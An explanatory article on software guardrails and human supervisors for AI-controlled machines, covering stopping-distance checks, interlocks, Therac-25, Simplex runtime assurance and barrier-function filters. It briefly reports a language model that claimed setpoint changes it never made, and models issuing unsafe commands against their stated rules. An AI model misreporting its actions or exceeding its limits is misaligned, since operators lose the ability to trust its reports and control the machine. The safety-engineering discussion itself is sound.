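# Output Guardrails for AI-Controlled Physical Systems: What Software Checks Catch and Where Human Supervisors Fail

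## What is an output guardrail, and where does it sit between an AI and a machine?

An output guardrail (or guard) is software that checks the commands an AI system sends to a machine, such as a car, warehouse robot, drone or chemical plant. It sits between the AI and the machine, and can block, change or replace a command before the machine carries it out. Engineers write the guard separately from the AI, usually as conventional code, and it applies the same checks however the AI arrived at a command.

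Devices that block dangerous commands are much older than AI, but now they also guard learned controllers. These controllers get their behaviour from training examples, so engineers cannot tell from the design what one will do in an unfamiliar situation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that roboticists rarely trust such controllers unconditionally. A guardrail is attractive because it acts before an unsafe motion happens. Production cars now use this arrangement. NVIDIA describes its driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an AI system that does the core driving, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. The company's description does not show how much the second system helps.

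### One command through the loop

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the simple example of a robot in a warehouse aisle that has been instructed to "move to the target pallet". (Its author heads STATE16, a company in this field.) The robot's sensors measure distances, wheel speeds and so on. Software uses these measurements to build a world model, which is the system's internal estimate of the robot's state and the objects around it. State means the physical quantities that determine what can happen next, such as position and speed for a robot, or temperature and pressure for a reactor.

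*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a world model into two parts. The local model records where things are now, and the domain model describes how they behave, such as how fast a vehicle can brake, how tyres grip and how long a person takes to react. The AI controller, the learned system that proposes commands, uses both to choose its next move. In some recent designs, a single network turns camera images into motor commands and contains no map that an engineer could inspect, so the guard needs its own world model.

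Suppose the AI controller proposes to drive forward at 1.2 metres per second. The guard works out how much room the robot needs to stop: the ground it covers during the delay between sensing and braking, plus the braking distance, plus a margin. In symbols,

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay, a the braking deceleration and m the margin. With Or's figures (a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, a margin of 0.2 metres) the sum is 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20, or 0.95 metres. But something blocks part of the robot's view, and it has reliable readings for only 0.8 metres ahead. The command fails the check.

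According to Or, a guard can authorise a command, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback controller, or escalate to a person. A fallback controller is a simple, well-verified controller that takes over when the guard rejects a command, for instance one that only brakes. In the warehouse, the guard could change the speed to 1.0 metre per second, since the same calculation then gives 0.76 metres, which fits. The final command goes to the actuator, which is the motor, brake or valve that turns it into force. The robot moves, the sensors take new readings and the loop starts again.

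This check depends entirely on the 0.8 metre figure. If the guard takes that figure from the same camera feed or map as the AI controller, a fault in that source can make both wrong at once, even if a diagram shows them as separate components. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classifies this danger as common-cause failure.

### Hazards, safe states and errors

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. In the aisle, the hazard is a robot moving too fast for the space it has, and the harm is a collision. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing how systems become dangerous, more specifically defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. Its example is a radioactive release from a nuclear plant. Whether the release hurts anyone depends on the wind and where people live, but engineers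 can control only the release. Safety measures, including guards, are therefore designed to prevent or control the hazard.

A safe state is a condition the machine can stay in without causing harm. For the warehouse robot that means standing still, but *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), warns against assuming the same of every machine. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power to an arm may release whatever it is holding. The machinery standard cited in the survey therefore distinguishes between cutting power at once, braking under control and then cutting power, and braking with the power left on. Even after reaching a safe state, a robot with a full mug in its gripper still needs some way to carry on, or someone to take the mug.

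A guard can make two kinds of mistake: a missed hazard, where it lets a dangerous command or situation through, and a false intervention, where it blocks a command or takes over when nothing was wrong. Reducing one usually increases the other. If engineers raise the warehouse robot's margin from 0.2 metres to half a metre, it will hit fewer things but also stall in aisles it could have passed. False interventions are hard to count because when a guard brakes successfully, there is no collision to show that braking was necessary. Gao and colleagues note that, for alarms in general, an alarm that leads someone to prevent a failure is not false merely because the failure never happened. Measuring an error rate therefore requires independent evidence of what would have happened without the intervention.

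### Checking a motor command and checking a sentence

The best-known AI guardrails are chatbot filters, which look for harmful instructions, private data or abuse in text. Checking a motor command is a different task. The command has units and a range. An engineer can use physics to predict its consequences, often with a formula as short as the one above, and can state in advance which values are too large. Whether a sentence is harmful depends on what it means, who reads it and why. For example, a statement that mixing two cleaning agents gives off poisonous gas is a warning when printed on a bottle, but harmful in reply to someone who has asked how to hurt a flatmate.

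So a text filter would not have helped in the aisle. As Or observes, a check on the meaning of "Move to the target pallet" would pass it as harmless, even as the robot set off towards an obstacle it could not stop in time to avoid.

A physical check is not better than a text filter in every respect. A text filter checks the exact text, whereas a guard on a motor command has only an estimate of the world the command will act on. Much physical harm also depends on what an action means. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can obey every force and speed limit and still carry a cup to a destination that an attacker chose. A range check on joint angles would not catch that movement either, because every angle would be within range.

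*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) connects the two fields by applying a control engineering design to generative AI. The design has a check that scores each candidate action, a fallback that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for when to switch to it. A chatbot filter typically just refuses, but this design is meant to return the system to safety. Refusal alone is seldom an option for a machine already in motion, because the machine keeps moving while the guard withholds the next command.

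### Same input, same verdict

Conventional guards are usually deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same verdict. Many AI controllers instead draw each action from a probability distribution, so they may propose different moves in identical circumstances. With a deterministic guard, engineers can replay an incident and get the same result, and if the program is small enough, they can prove what it will do for every possible input.

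It does not make the verdict correct. Thrust reversers slow an airliner after touchdown, and software prevents pilots from deploying them in the air. The software infers a landing from signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water and those signs never appeared. The pilots gave the right command, but the software blocked it, which was a false intervention in the vocabulary above, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

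A similar but worse failure occurred on a Learjet 60 in South Carolina in September 2008. The pilots were abandoning a take-off when a tyre burst and damaged the sensors on the landing gear. The computer then classed the aircraft as airborne, ignored the command for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead. Thomas (2020), in teaching slides on the crash, stresses that it had many causes, but also that the control system operated "exactly as designed". The software would have responded the same way every time it received those sensor readings.

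Cases like these are a reason to be wary of the word "guardrail". The University of York, in *New white paper* (2024), asked whether the popular picture of AI guardrails is too simple, and looked to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Unlike a steel barrier beside a road, a guard on a motor command works only if its measurements are right and its rule fits the situation.

### Why guard the AI instead of proving it safe?

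Although guards can fail like this, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers could not feasibly test an AI enough to justify leaving the guard out. The standard for airliners is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type, which works out to about one per billion flight hours. If engineers test a system for some number of hours without a failure and have no other evidence, the best prediction is an even chance that it will run for the same number of hours again without failing. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours by testing, they would therefore have to test for around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the testing would take more than a century.

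Regulators can certify airliners because engineers also examine the design until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. Failure-free hours of testing then support a prediction about ten times as long. Examining a design this way requires understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider out of reach at present for a neural network with millions or billions of learned weights.

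They contrast two approaches. The first, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, seeks assurance for the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. The second, which they prefer and call the dependability perspective, minimises trust in the AI. Engineers surround it with simpler systems, some of them conventional enough to verify, and base the safety case on those systems. Using a verified guard and fallback to make an unverified controller safe is called runtime assurance.

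A guard works best when it can check safety without using AI. If a drone is assumed to be safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, even if the AI controller is opaque. A self-driving car is harder to guard. A conventional guard can check whether a manoeuvre is safe given the positions of other road users, but those positions normally come from a learned perception system, which is also difficult to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and describe their two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, with most real systems needing something of both. They also note that a guard adds complexity and can introduce failures of its own. Sometimes it is better to simplify the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, where it does not need sophisticated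 perception.

I think they make a very strong case against relying on tests, but their case for guards is only as strong as the guard's information about the world.

### The person as the other safeguard

The other common safeguard is a supervisor, a person assigned to watch the AI controller and intervene. The title covers two quite different jobs.

In one arrangement, the machine waits for a person to approve a command before acting. Gao and colleagues describe such a system, called KnowNo, in which a language model scores the robot's possible next actions and a statistical procedure narrows the list. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot stops and a person chooses. The procedure limits how often the right action is removed, provided new tasks resemble the ones used to calibrate it. It does not certify that the action is physically safe.

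In the other job, the person watches a system run, and the machine carries on unless the person acts. The same people can do both jobs. In the aircraft braking system that Leveson and Thomas use as their teaching example, the flight crew decide when the aircraft needs to brake, which makes them commanders. They must also monitor the automatic brake unit and brake by hand if it malfunctions, which they can do only if the cockpit shows them the malfunction.

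A person watching a robot has to step in before a deadline, which a person approving its actions does not face. At 1.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot crosses its 0.8 metres of clear floor in two thirds of a second, which leaves very little time to notice the problem, understand it and reach a stop button. Gao and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a safe way to wait when a handover takes longer than the safety margin allows. The watcher must also stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect known as the vigilance decrement.

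A machine with both safeguards can therefore still be badly protected if the software check relies on inaccurate information about the world and the supervisor looks up too late. How well the machine is protected depends on the conditions under which each safeguard works.

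## Which unsafe commands can simple rules catch?

The warehouse guard had to calculate a stopping distance before it could check a speed. Many guards use simpler checks that compare each command with limits engineers set in advance. They usually run several of these checks in sequence and reject a command as soon as it fails one.

Suppose an AI controller manages the chlorine in a water treatment plant's storage tank, which holds 1,000 cubic metres of water. Every ten minutes it sends a number, and two pumps add that many grams of chlorine. Adding 1,000 grams to a full tank raises the concentration by 1 milligram per litre (mg/L). The water normally contains 1 mg/L, and the plant classes anything above 4 mg/L as harmful. All figures for this plant are illustrative.

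### Checks on the command itself

The guard first checks that a command has the expected fields, each with the right type of value and the right unit. It needs only a written specification to do this. The check catches an empty field, or a word where a number should be. It also catches "not a number", a special value that computers produce when a calculation has no valid result. In standard computer arithmetic, no "greater than" comparison with that value is true, so a later rule that rejects doses above 500 would let it through.

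The guard next checks the command against a list of allowed commands. This AI controller may only set the chlorine dose, so the guard rejects an instruction to open the drain valve. This check needs no measurements.

The range check compares the number with a minimum and a maximum, here 0 and 500 grams. Suppose the AI controller calculates a 300-gram dose in milligrams and sends 300,000. The plant's interface accepts a number without a unit, so the command passes the format check, but the range check rejects it. Otherwise the pumps would be set to add 300 kilograms. If the AI controller instead works in kilograms and sends 0.3, the number is within range, so the command passes and the tank gets almost no chlorine.

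A rate check may catch that mistake. It limits how much a dose can change from the last accepted one, here to 100 grams, so the guard has to store that dose. A drop from 300 grams to 0.3 fails the check, as does a jump from 100 grams to 450, which the range check would pass. The guard can refuse the jump or reduce it to 200 grams and let the dose climb over several steps. The check misses the mistake if the AI controller has been working in kilograms since it started, because there is no sudden drop to detect.

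Rate limits also protect machinery. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a language model that proposes control settings for machines that run long sheets of material over rollers. A rate limit prevents abrupt changes in torque from damaging the actuators. Engineers have to exempt emergency actions from the limit, because slowing a shutdown would be dangerous.

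### Checks on the machine and its surroundings

The remaining checks need information about the equipment. An actuator check uses the pumps' rating and current status to determine whether they can carry out a command. Together, the two pumps can add 500 grams in ten minutes, but if one is out for maintenance, the other can add only 250. A command to add 400 grams in that time is then within the allowed range but impossible to carry out, and the AI controller may continue as though all 400 grams had been added.

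Machines that move need limits in space as well. An exclusion zone is a region that no part of the machine may enter, and a virtual cage is one it may not leave. The guard needs the boundaries and the machine's position in the same coordinates. For a robot arm, it must also calculate where the elbow and any gripped object will be, and check the whole path. An arm can hit a worker while moving from one side of them to the other, even if every joint angle stays in range. The guard must also act early enough for a fast-moving machine to stop before the boundary.

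An interlock forbids an action unless a condition holds. A microwave oven has an interlock that stops it from running with the door open. In the water plant, an interlock could forbid dosing unless a mixer is running, so that chlorine does not collect around the inlet. The guard needs a trustworthy reading of the condition, in this case whether the mixer is running. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) took some of their examples in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* from the control program of a real filling station, where one rule forbids running the pump unless its door is locked.

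### Safe doses that add up to a harmful one

Suppose the chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading, and the AI controller responds by adding 400 grams every ten minutes. The guard approves every dose, because each command has the right format, is on the list, is within range and matches the one before, and both pumps and the mixer are working. If no water enters or leaves and the chlorine does not break down, the concentration after n doses is 1 + 0.4n mg/L. Seven doses bring it to 3.8 mg/L. The eighth, 70 minutes after the first, raises it to 4.2 mg/L, over the limit.

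A running-total rule catches this. The guard adds up the doses it has accepted over a period and refuses any new dose that would take the total over a budget. Starting from 1 mg/L, the full tank can take (4 − 1) × 1,000 = 3,000 grams before it reaches the limit. With a budget of 2,000 grams in any twelve hours, the guard accepts five doses of 400 grams, which bring the tank to 3 mg/L, and refuses the sixth.

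This is still a rule about commands, and it relies on assumptions about the tank. If the tank is only half full, the same 2,000 grams raises the concentration by 4 mg/L instead of 2, to a harmful 5 mg/L. If the plant has just refilled the tank with untreated water, the budget may block chlorine that the water needs. A rule on the state avoids both problems by predicting the concentration that a dose would produce:

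c + D/V ≤ 4

where c is the current concentration in mg/L, D the dose in grams and V the volume of water in cubic metres. In a full tank at 1 mg/L, a dose of 400 grams gives 1.4 and passes. At 3.8 mg/L, the same dose gives 4.2 and fails.

A rule that checks only the current command cannot always be right when the same command is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Taukoor and colleagues prove this in general, using the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is safe when a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching into the machine, is clear, and dangerous when something interrupts the beams. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Guessing does not help, because a rule that allows the command with probability q is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the dangerous case, so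 on average it still gets one of the two right. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about "move forward", which is safe in open space but not near a cliff.

Taukoor and colleagues also tested four fairly small language models on 15 such pairs of cases. Without the machine's state, none could reliably tell the two cases in a pair apart, even when the prompt included the safety rules. With the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. An ordinary program was guaranteed to get all 15 right, and did, because it applied the same rules that defined the correct answers. Written limits did help when a command could be judged without knowing the state. One model refused 8 of 35 out-of-range commands without the limits and 32 with them. The test was small and ran no commands on equipment, but the proof does not depend on its results.

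The state rule can also fail in the water plant, because it takes c from the stuck sensor and would therefore allow the eighth dose just as it would the first. The running total needs only the guard's own log and would still stop the dosing, so a careful engineer would use both rules.

### Therac-25: an interlock that depended on software

An interlock also depends on the hardware or software that enforces it. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine had no AI. Hospital operators gave the commands, and conventional software determined whether the machine carried them out.

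The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. The beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. The main hazard was firing the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

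An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL relied more on software for these functions in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly went back to correct it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any change the operator began and finished in that time. Her correction changed the turntable setting but left the beam set for X-rays. The screen showed that the beam was ready, so she turned it on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed the key to proceed, which was the normal response to the machine's frequent pauses. Later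 simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed. The patient died five months later. Within three weeks of the accident, the same fault gave another patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

The software checked the turntable's position, but a different bug made it skip the check in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program ran the check only if a certain counter was not zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass through its set-up routine, several hundred times per treatment. The counter was a single byte, which returns to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes, and the machine fired its full beam with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

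The Therac-20 turned out to contain the Tyler bug too, which makes it an unusually direct comparison. At the University of Chicago, one of these machines blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, traced the failures to the odd ways beginners edited the treatment settings. The software made the same error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

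A consultant and a Canadian regulator had asked for an independent check on the turntable in 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL did not install one at the time. After the second accident in Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included:

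- a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and a block on turning the beam on in the wrong position
- a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse
- fixes for the known bugs, and clearer error messages
- a requirement that operators re-enter all the settings after any interruption related to the dose.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on any single cause, and they also criticise AECL's software practices and its failure to follow up reports. But they are clear that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. The same lesson applies to a guard, which is also software and, for the worst hazards, needs a backup that still works when it fails. In *The Therac-25*, a follow-up thirty years later, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so they may not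 be independent.

### Tests on commands from AI

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested rule checks on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. They let language models change a setpoint, a target value that the plant's ordinary controllers try to maintain. Fixed code checked whether the setpoint was on the allowed list, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently made a change. It then limited the size of each step and the total change per hour and overall, and enforced a wait between changes.

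Over 14 runs, 61 commands reached this code, and it refused 25. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that the run did not allow, and one was too large a step. The other nine had passed the list and range checks but exceeded the limit on cumulative change.

The 25 refused commands would not necessarily have caused accidents. The researchers had not told the models which setpoint they could change, and left them to find out from the refusals. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with another setpoint that the models could change in some runs. The rules also restricted useful work. One task was to warm a chamber by 0.6°C, but the cumulative limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5°C. That was still within the target band, which started at 0.3°C, and the models reached their target band in 12 of the 14 runs.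 The code's log was also useful for checking the models' reports. In one run, a model reported five setpoint changes over more than three hours in which, according to the log, it had issued no commands.

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, tested whether telling an AI the rules is enough to prevent unsafe commands. They used software that lets a language model move motors at an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They wrote 50 scenarios designed to produce dangerous commands and ran each with four models, using a simulated motor controller. When the rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials resulted in an unsafe command. Nine of these were single moves that were too large, and four had targets out of range. When code checked position limits, limit switches, move size, speed and the duration of continuous movement, there were no unsafe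 commands.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the code enforced the same rules that the scenarios were designed to break. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that all four models sometimes broke rules in their instructions. However, the scenarios were deliberately hostile, so the failures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

Badly placed limits can make a guard intervene constantly, even when the plant is operating well. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) counted 590 interventions by a nine-rule guard on a simulated distillation column. The plant's operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, which caused 534 of them. The remedy is to separate the target from the limit, because improving the AI controller would not solve the problem.

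Even well-placed limits cover only what engineers thought to write down. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language model operating a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers. The interlocks block the same actions whether a human or the language model attempts them, but the safety software has no model of the coating process, so a run can satisfy every interlock and still produce a bad mirror. The researchers measure the mirror afterwards and can throw it away if it is bad, but a guard on a moving vehicle has to predict a command's result before letting it through.

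## How can a guard make sure a safe way out always remains?

A guard on a moving machine has to act while some command can still prevent harm. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle has not touched anything, so it has not broken a rule that only forbids contact. But it needs 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it will hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

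*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example of a car near a wall to distinguish two sets of states. The larger set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The smaller set contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely, given the limits of its motors and brakes. The vehicle 30 metres from the obstacle is in the larger set but not the smaller one.

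A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can still prevent harm from there. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the fallback as well as the machine. At 30 metres, a fallback that can only brake cannot stop in time, but one that can also steer might get round the obstacle. A safety filter is a guard that uses a model of how the machine moves to keep it in recoverable states.

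### The Simplex design

One well-established way to build such a guard is the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, its inventors proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. It combines an AI controller (or any other unverified controller), a fallback controller and a guard that switches between them. A typical cycle runs as follows:

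1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The guard uses its model of the machine to predict the state that the command would produce by the next cycle.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the guard passes the command.
4. If it is not, the guard sends the fallback controller's command instead.
5. The fallback keeps control until a rule for returning control allows the AI controller to resume.

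Suppose the vehicle's guard runs ten times a second and the AI controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In a tenth of a second the vehicle would cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, and it would then need 34.0 metres to stop. The guard therefore passes the command if the obstacle is more than 36 metres away, and otherwise brakes at full force. Without the prediction in step 2, the guard would check only the current state. It would let the vehicle accelerate at 35 metres, where it can still stop, and by the next cycle the vehicle would be too close to stop.

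If the guard returns control as soon as the AI controller's command passes again, control may switch between the AI controller and the fallback many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride. Switching can even make a machine unstable when each controller works well alone. Designers therefore often require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away, or keep the fallback in control for a fixed time or until a person approves the return.

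The safety proof goes one cycle at a time. The machine starts in a recoverable state. In each cycle, the guard either passes a command that leads to another recoverable state or uses the fallback, which by definition keeps the machine in recoverable states, so the machine never leaves them. The proof makes no assumption about the AI controller, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), which demonstrates the idea on a flying quadrotor, likewise certifies only the recovery behaviour and lets the everyday controller be aggressive, learned or experimental.

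Engineers still have to prove that the fallback keeps the machine inside the set of states the guard treats as recoverable, that every state in that set obeys the safety rules, and that the guard's own code is correct. Gao and colleagues add that the guard needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

For a vehicle on a straight road, one formula describes the whole recoverable set, but for most machines the set is hard to work out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method in which engineers identify only a small set of states that are certainly safe, such as standing still on the ground. While the machine runs, the guard simulates what would happen if the fallback took over after the proposed command. It passes the command only if the simulated machine stays within every limit on the way and ends in the small safe set. Longer simulations allow the machine to enter more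 states, but they are less accurate. The simulation checks a limited number of instants, so it can miss a brief violation between two of them unless engineers tighten the limits to compensate.

### Checking the fallback at run time

Requiring a proof for the fallback rules out some good ones, such as a neural network trained to find evasive manoeuvres. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by checking the fallback's output during operation. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.)

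Their guard always stores a plan it has already checked. In each cycle, the AI controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller writes a new plan that begins with it. The guard then simulates the whole plan. If disturbances such as wind could affect the machine, it calculates the full range of states they could produce. It accepts the plan only if the machine would obey the safety rules at every step and could then repeat the last command forever without breaking them. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. The guard then sends the machine the next command in the stored plan.

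In the vehicle, the fallback might propose the plan "accelerate for a tenth of a second, brake at full force until stationary, then stay there". The vehicle would travel 36 metres while carrying it out. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the guard accepts the plan and the vehicle accelerates. If the fallback then fails in the next cycle and produces a nonsensical plan, the guard rejects it and continues with the old one, in which the next command is to brake. The guard also continues with the old plan if its own simulation takes too long.

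Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a safe plan and the guard accepts only safe plans. A guard could meet this condition by rejecting every plan and leaving the vehicle parked, so they also prove that the AI controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the guard accepts every safe plan.

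In a test of black-box Simplex, neural networks chose the manoeuvres for 15 simulated F-16 aircraft crossing a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly. With black-box Simplex, every pair stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, and the aircraft fell into a pattern like traffic on a roundabout. The proof requires an accurate model of how the aircraft move, which is much easier to get in a simulation than in flight.

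### A filter for a vehicle approaching an obstacle

The switching guard above brakes at full force or not at all. Another kind of safety filter changes the AI controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. It often does this with a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside the set of recoverable states, zero at its edge and negative outside.

For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking available. A suitable function is

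h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the distance that would be left over if the vehicle braked at full force now. The filter limits how quickly this spare distance can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, so h never becomes negative.

The next step is to turn this into a limit on the acceleration u. The distance shrinks at the vehicle's speed, so dd/dt = −v. The speed changes at the rate u, so the stopping distance v²/(2b) changes at the rate vu/b. Together these give

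dh/dt = −v − vu/b

Substituting this into the condition gives −v − vu/b ≥ −αh, and rearranging for a moving vehicle gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

If v is 20 metres per second, b is 6 metres per second squared and α is 1 per second, then with the obstacle 80 metres away, h is 80 − 33.3, or 46.7 metres. The limit on u is 6 × (46.7/20 − 1), or 8 metres per second squared, so the filter leaves a proposed acceleration of 2 metres per second squared unchanged. At 50 metres, h is 16.7 metres and the limit is −1, so the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared.

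At the edge of the recoverable set, where h is zero, the formula requires full braking (u ≤ −b). It never requires harder braking while h is positive or zero, so the brakes can always deliver what is required. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a separate condition that every barrier function must meet, because a filter is useless if no available command satisfies it.

The stopping distance in h is also essential. If an engineer used h = d, dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter could not work out an acceleration. *SAFTER* (2026) makes the more general point that when actuators have limited power, controlling the safety margin now does not guarantee that the machine will be recoverable later.

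The value of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 0.5, the limit at 80 metres would be 1, so the filter would already halve the proposed acceleration. With α = 2, it would still allow an acceleration of 4 at 50 metres.

So far the vehicle has responded instantly. As with the warehouse robot, a delay of τ seconds adds vτ metres to the stopping distance, so the function becomes

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

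The same steps as before give a new limit:

u ≤ (αh − v)/(τ + v/b)

A half-second delay adds 10 metres to the distance the vehicle needs to stop. At 80 metres, the acceleration limit is 4.3 metres per second squared, and the proposed acceleration still passes. At 50 metres, h falls to 6.7 metres and the filter requires braking at 3.5 metres per second squared instead of 1. This margin is slightly too small if the vehicle is speeding up when the delay begins. At an acceleration of 2, it would cover 10.25 metres during the delay and reach 21 metres per second. It would need 47 metres in total to stop, but the formula allows for only 43.3.

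### Comparing four kinds of filter

A predictive filter, one of two other common methods, searches for a plan each time the AI controller proposes a command. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter passes the command unchanged if it can find a plan that starts with that command, obeys the limits and ends in a small safe set of states. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that allows such a plan. It never has to calculate the full set of recoverable states.

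Reachability analysis works backwards from the states that count as failures to find the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, even with the best possible commands. It can also allow for the worst disturbance within a stated range. The guard then intervenes only when the system reaches the edge of that set.

| Method | Guarantee depends on | Computing cost | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
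| Switching (Simplex) | A fallback that works from every state the guard accepts | Low if engineers know the recoverable set, otherwise one simulation per command | Acts late and abruptly, and rules out states that only a better fallback could rescue |
| Minimal correction (barrier function) | A valid h, and a command that always satisfies the condition | Low during operation, but finding h can be hard | Acts earlier and more gently, depending on α |
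| Predictive filter | A plan that reaches a safe set | High during operation, because the filter searches for a plan each time | Permits more when it can plan further ahead |
| Reachability analysis | An accurate solution for the modelled machine and disturbances | Very high in advance, low during operation | Permits the most for the disturbances it assumes |

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and barrier filters on a simulated vehicle whose main controller always accelerated towards an obstacle. Both types let the vehicle operate in similar regions, though the barrier filters were slightly more cautious because of α. The main difference was that the switching filters jumped between full acceleration and full braking, while the barrier filters changed the command gradually.

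The computation needed for reachability analysis rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. A computer usually divides each quantity into steps and solves the problem at every combination. With 100 steps each, a vehicle with only a position and a speed has 10,000 combinations, but a machine with six such quantities has a trillion. Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the computer also has to solve the problem again whenever the obstacles move, which a working robot does not have time to do.

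### What breaks the guarantees

All four methods rely on a model of how the machine moves. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, while the barrier filter still uses 6. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, it must brake as hard as it can immediately, but the filter's calculation, which is correct for a dry road, requires only 1 metre per second squared. A moment later, no command can prevent the collision.

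*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of error by testing a barrier filter on a simulated racing car. The filter used a simple model that ignored some of the forces on the car, and 29% to 35% of the runs were unsafe. The paper also introduced a filter that learned from data how the car moves. In a test on 200 new obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second, the car was unsafe in 12 layouts with its planner alone and in none with the learned filter. It completed the course as often with the filter as without it.

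Disturbances have a similar effect. A downhill slope of one in ten reduces the available braking by about 1 metre per second squared, which lengthens the stop from 33.3 to 40 metres. Engineers can design the filter for the worst disturbance they expect, but then it will be too cautious the rest of the time. On a dry road, a filter designed for the wet road would still brake at 4 metres per second squared from 50 metres away, when braking at 1 would have been enough.

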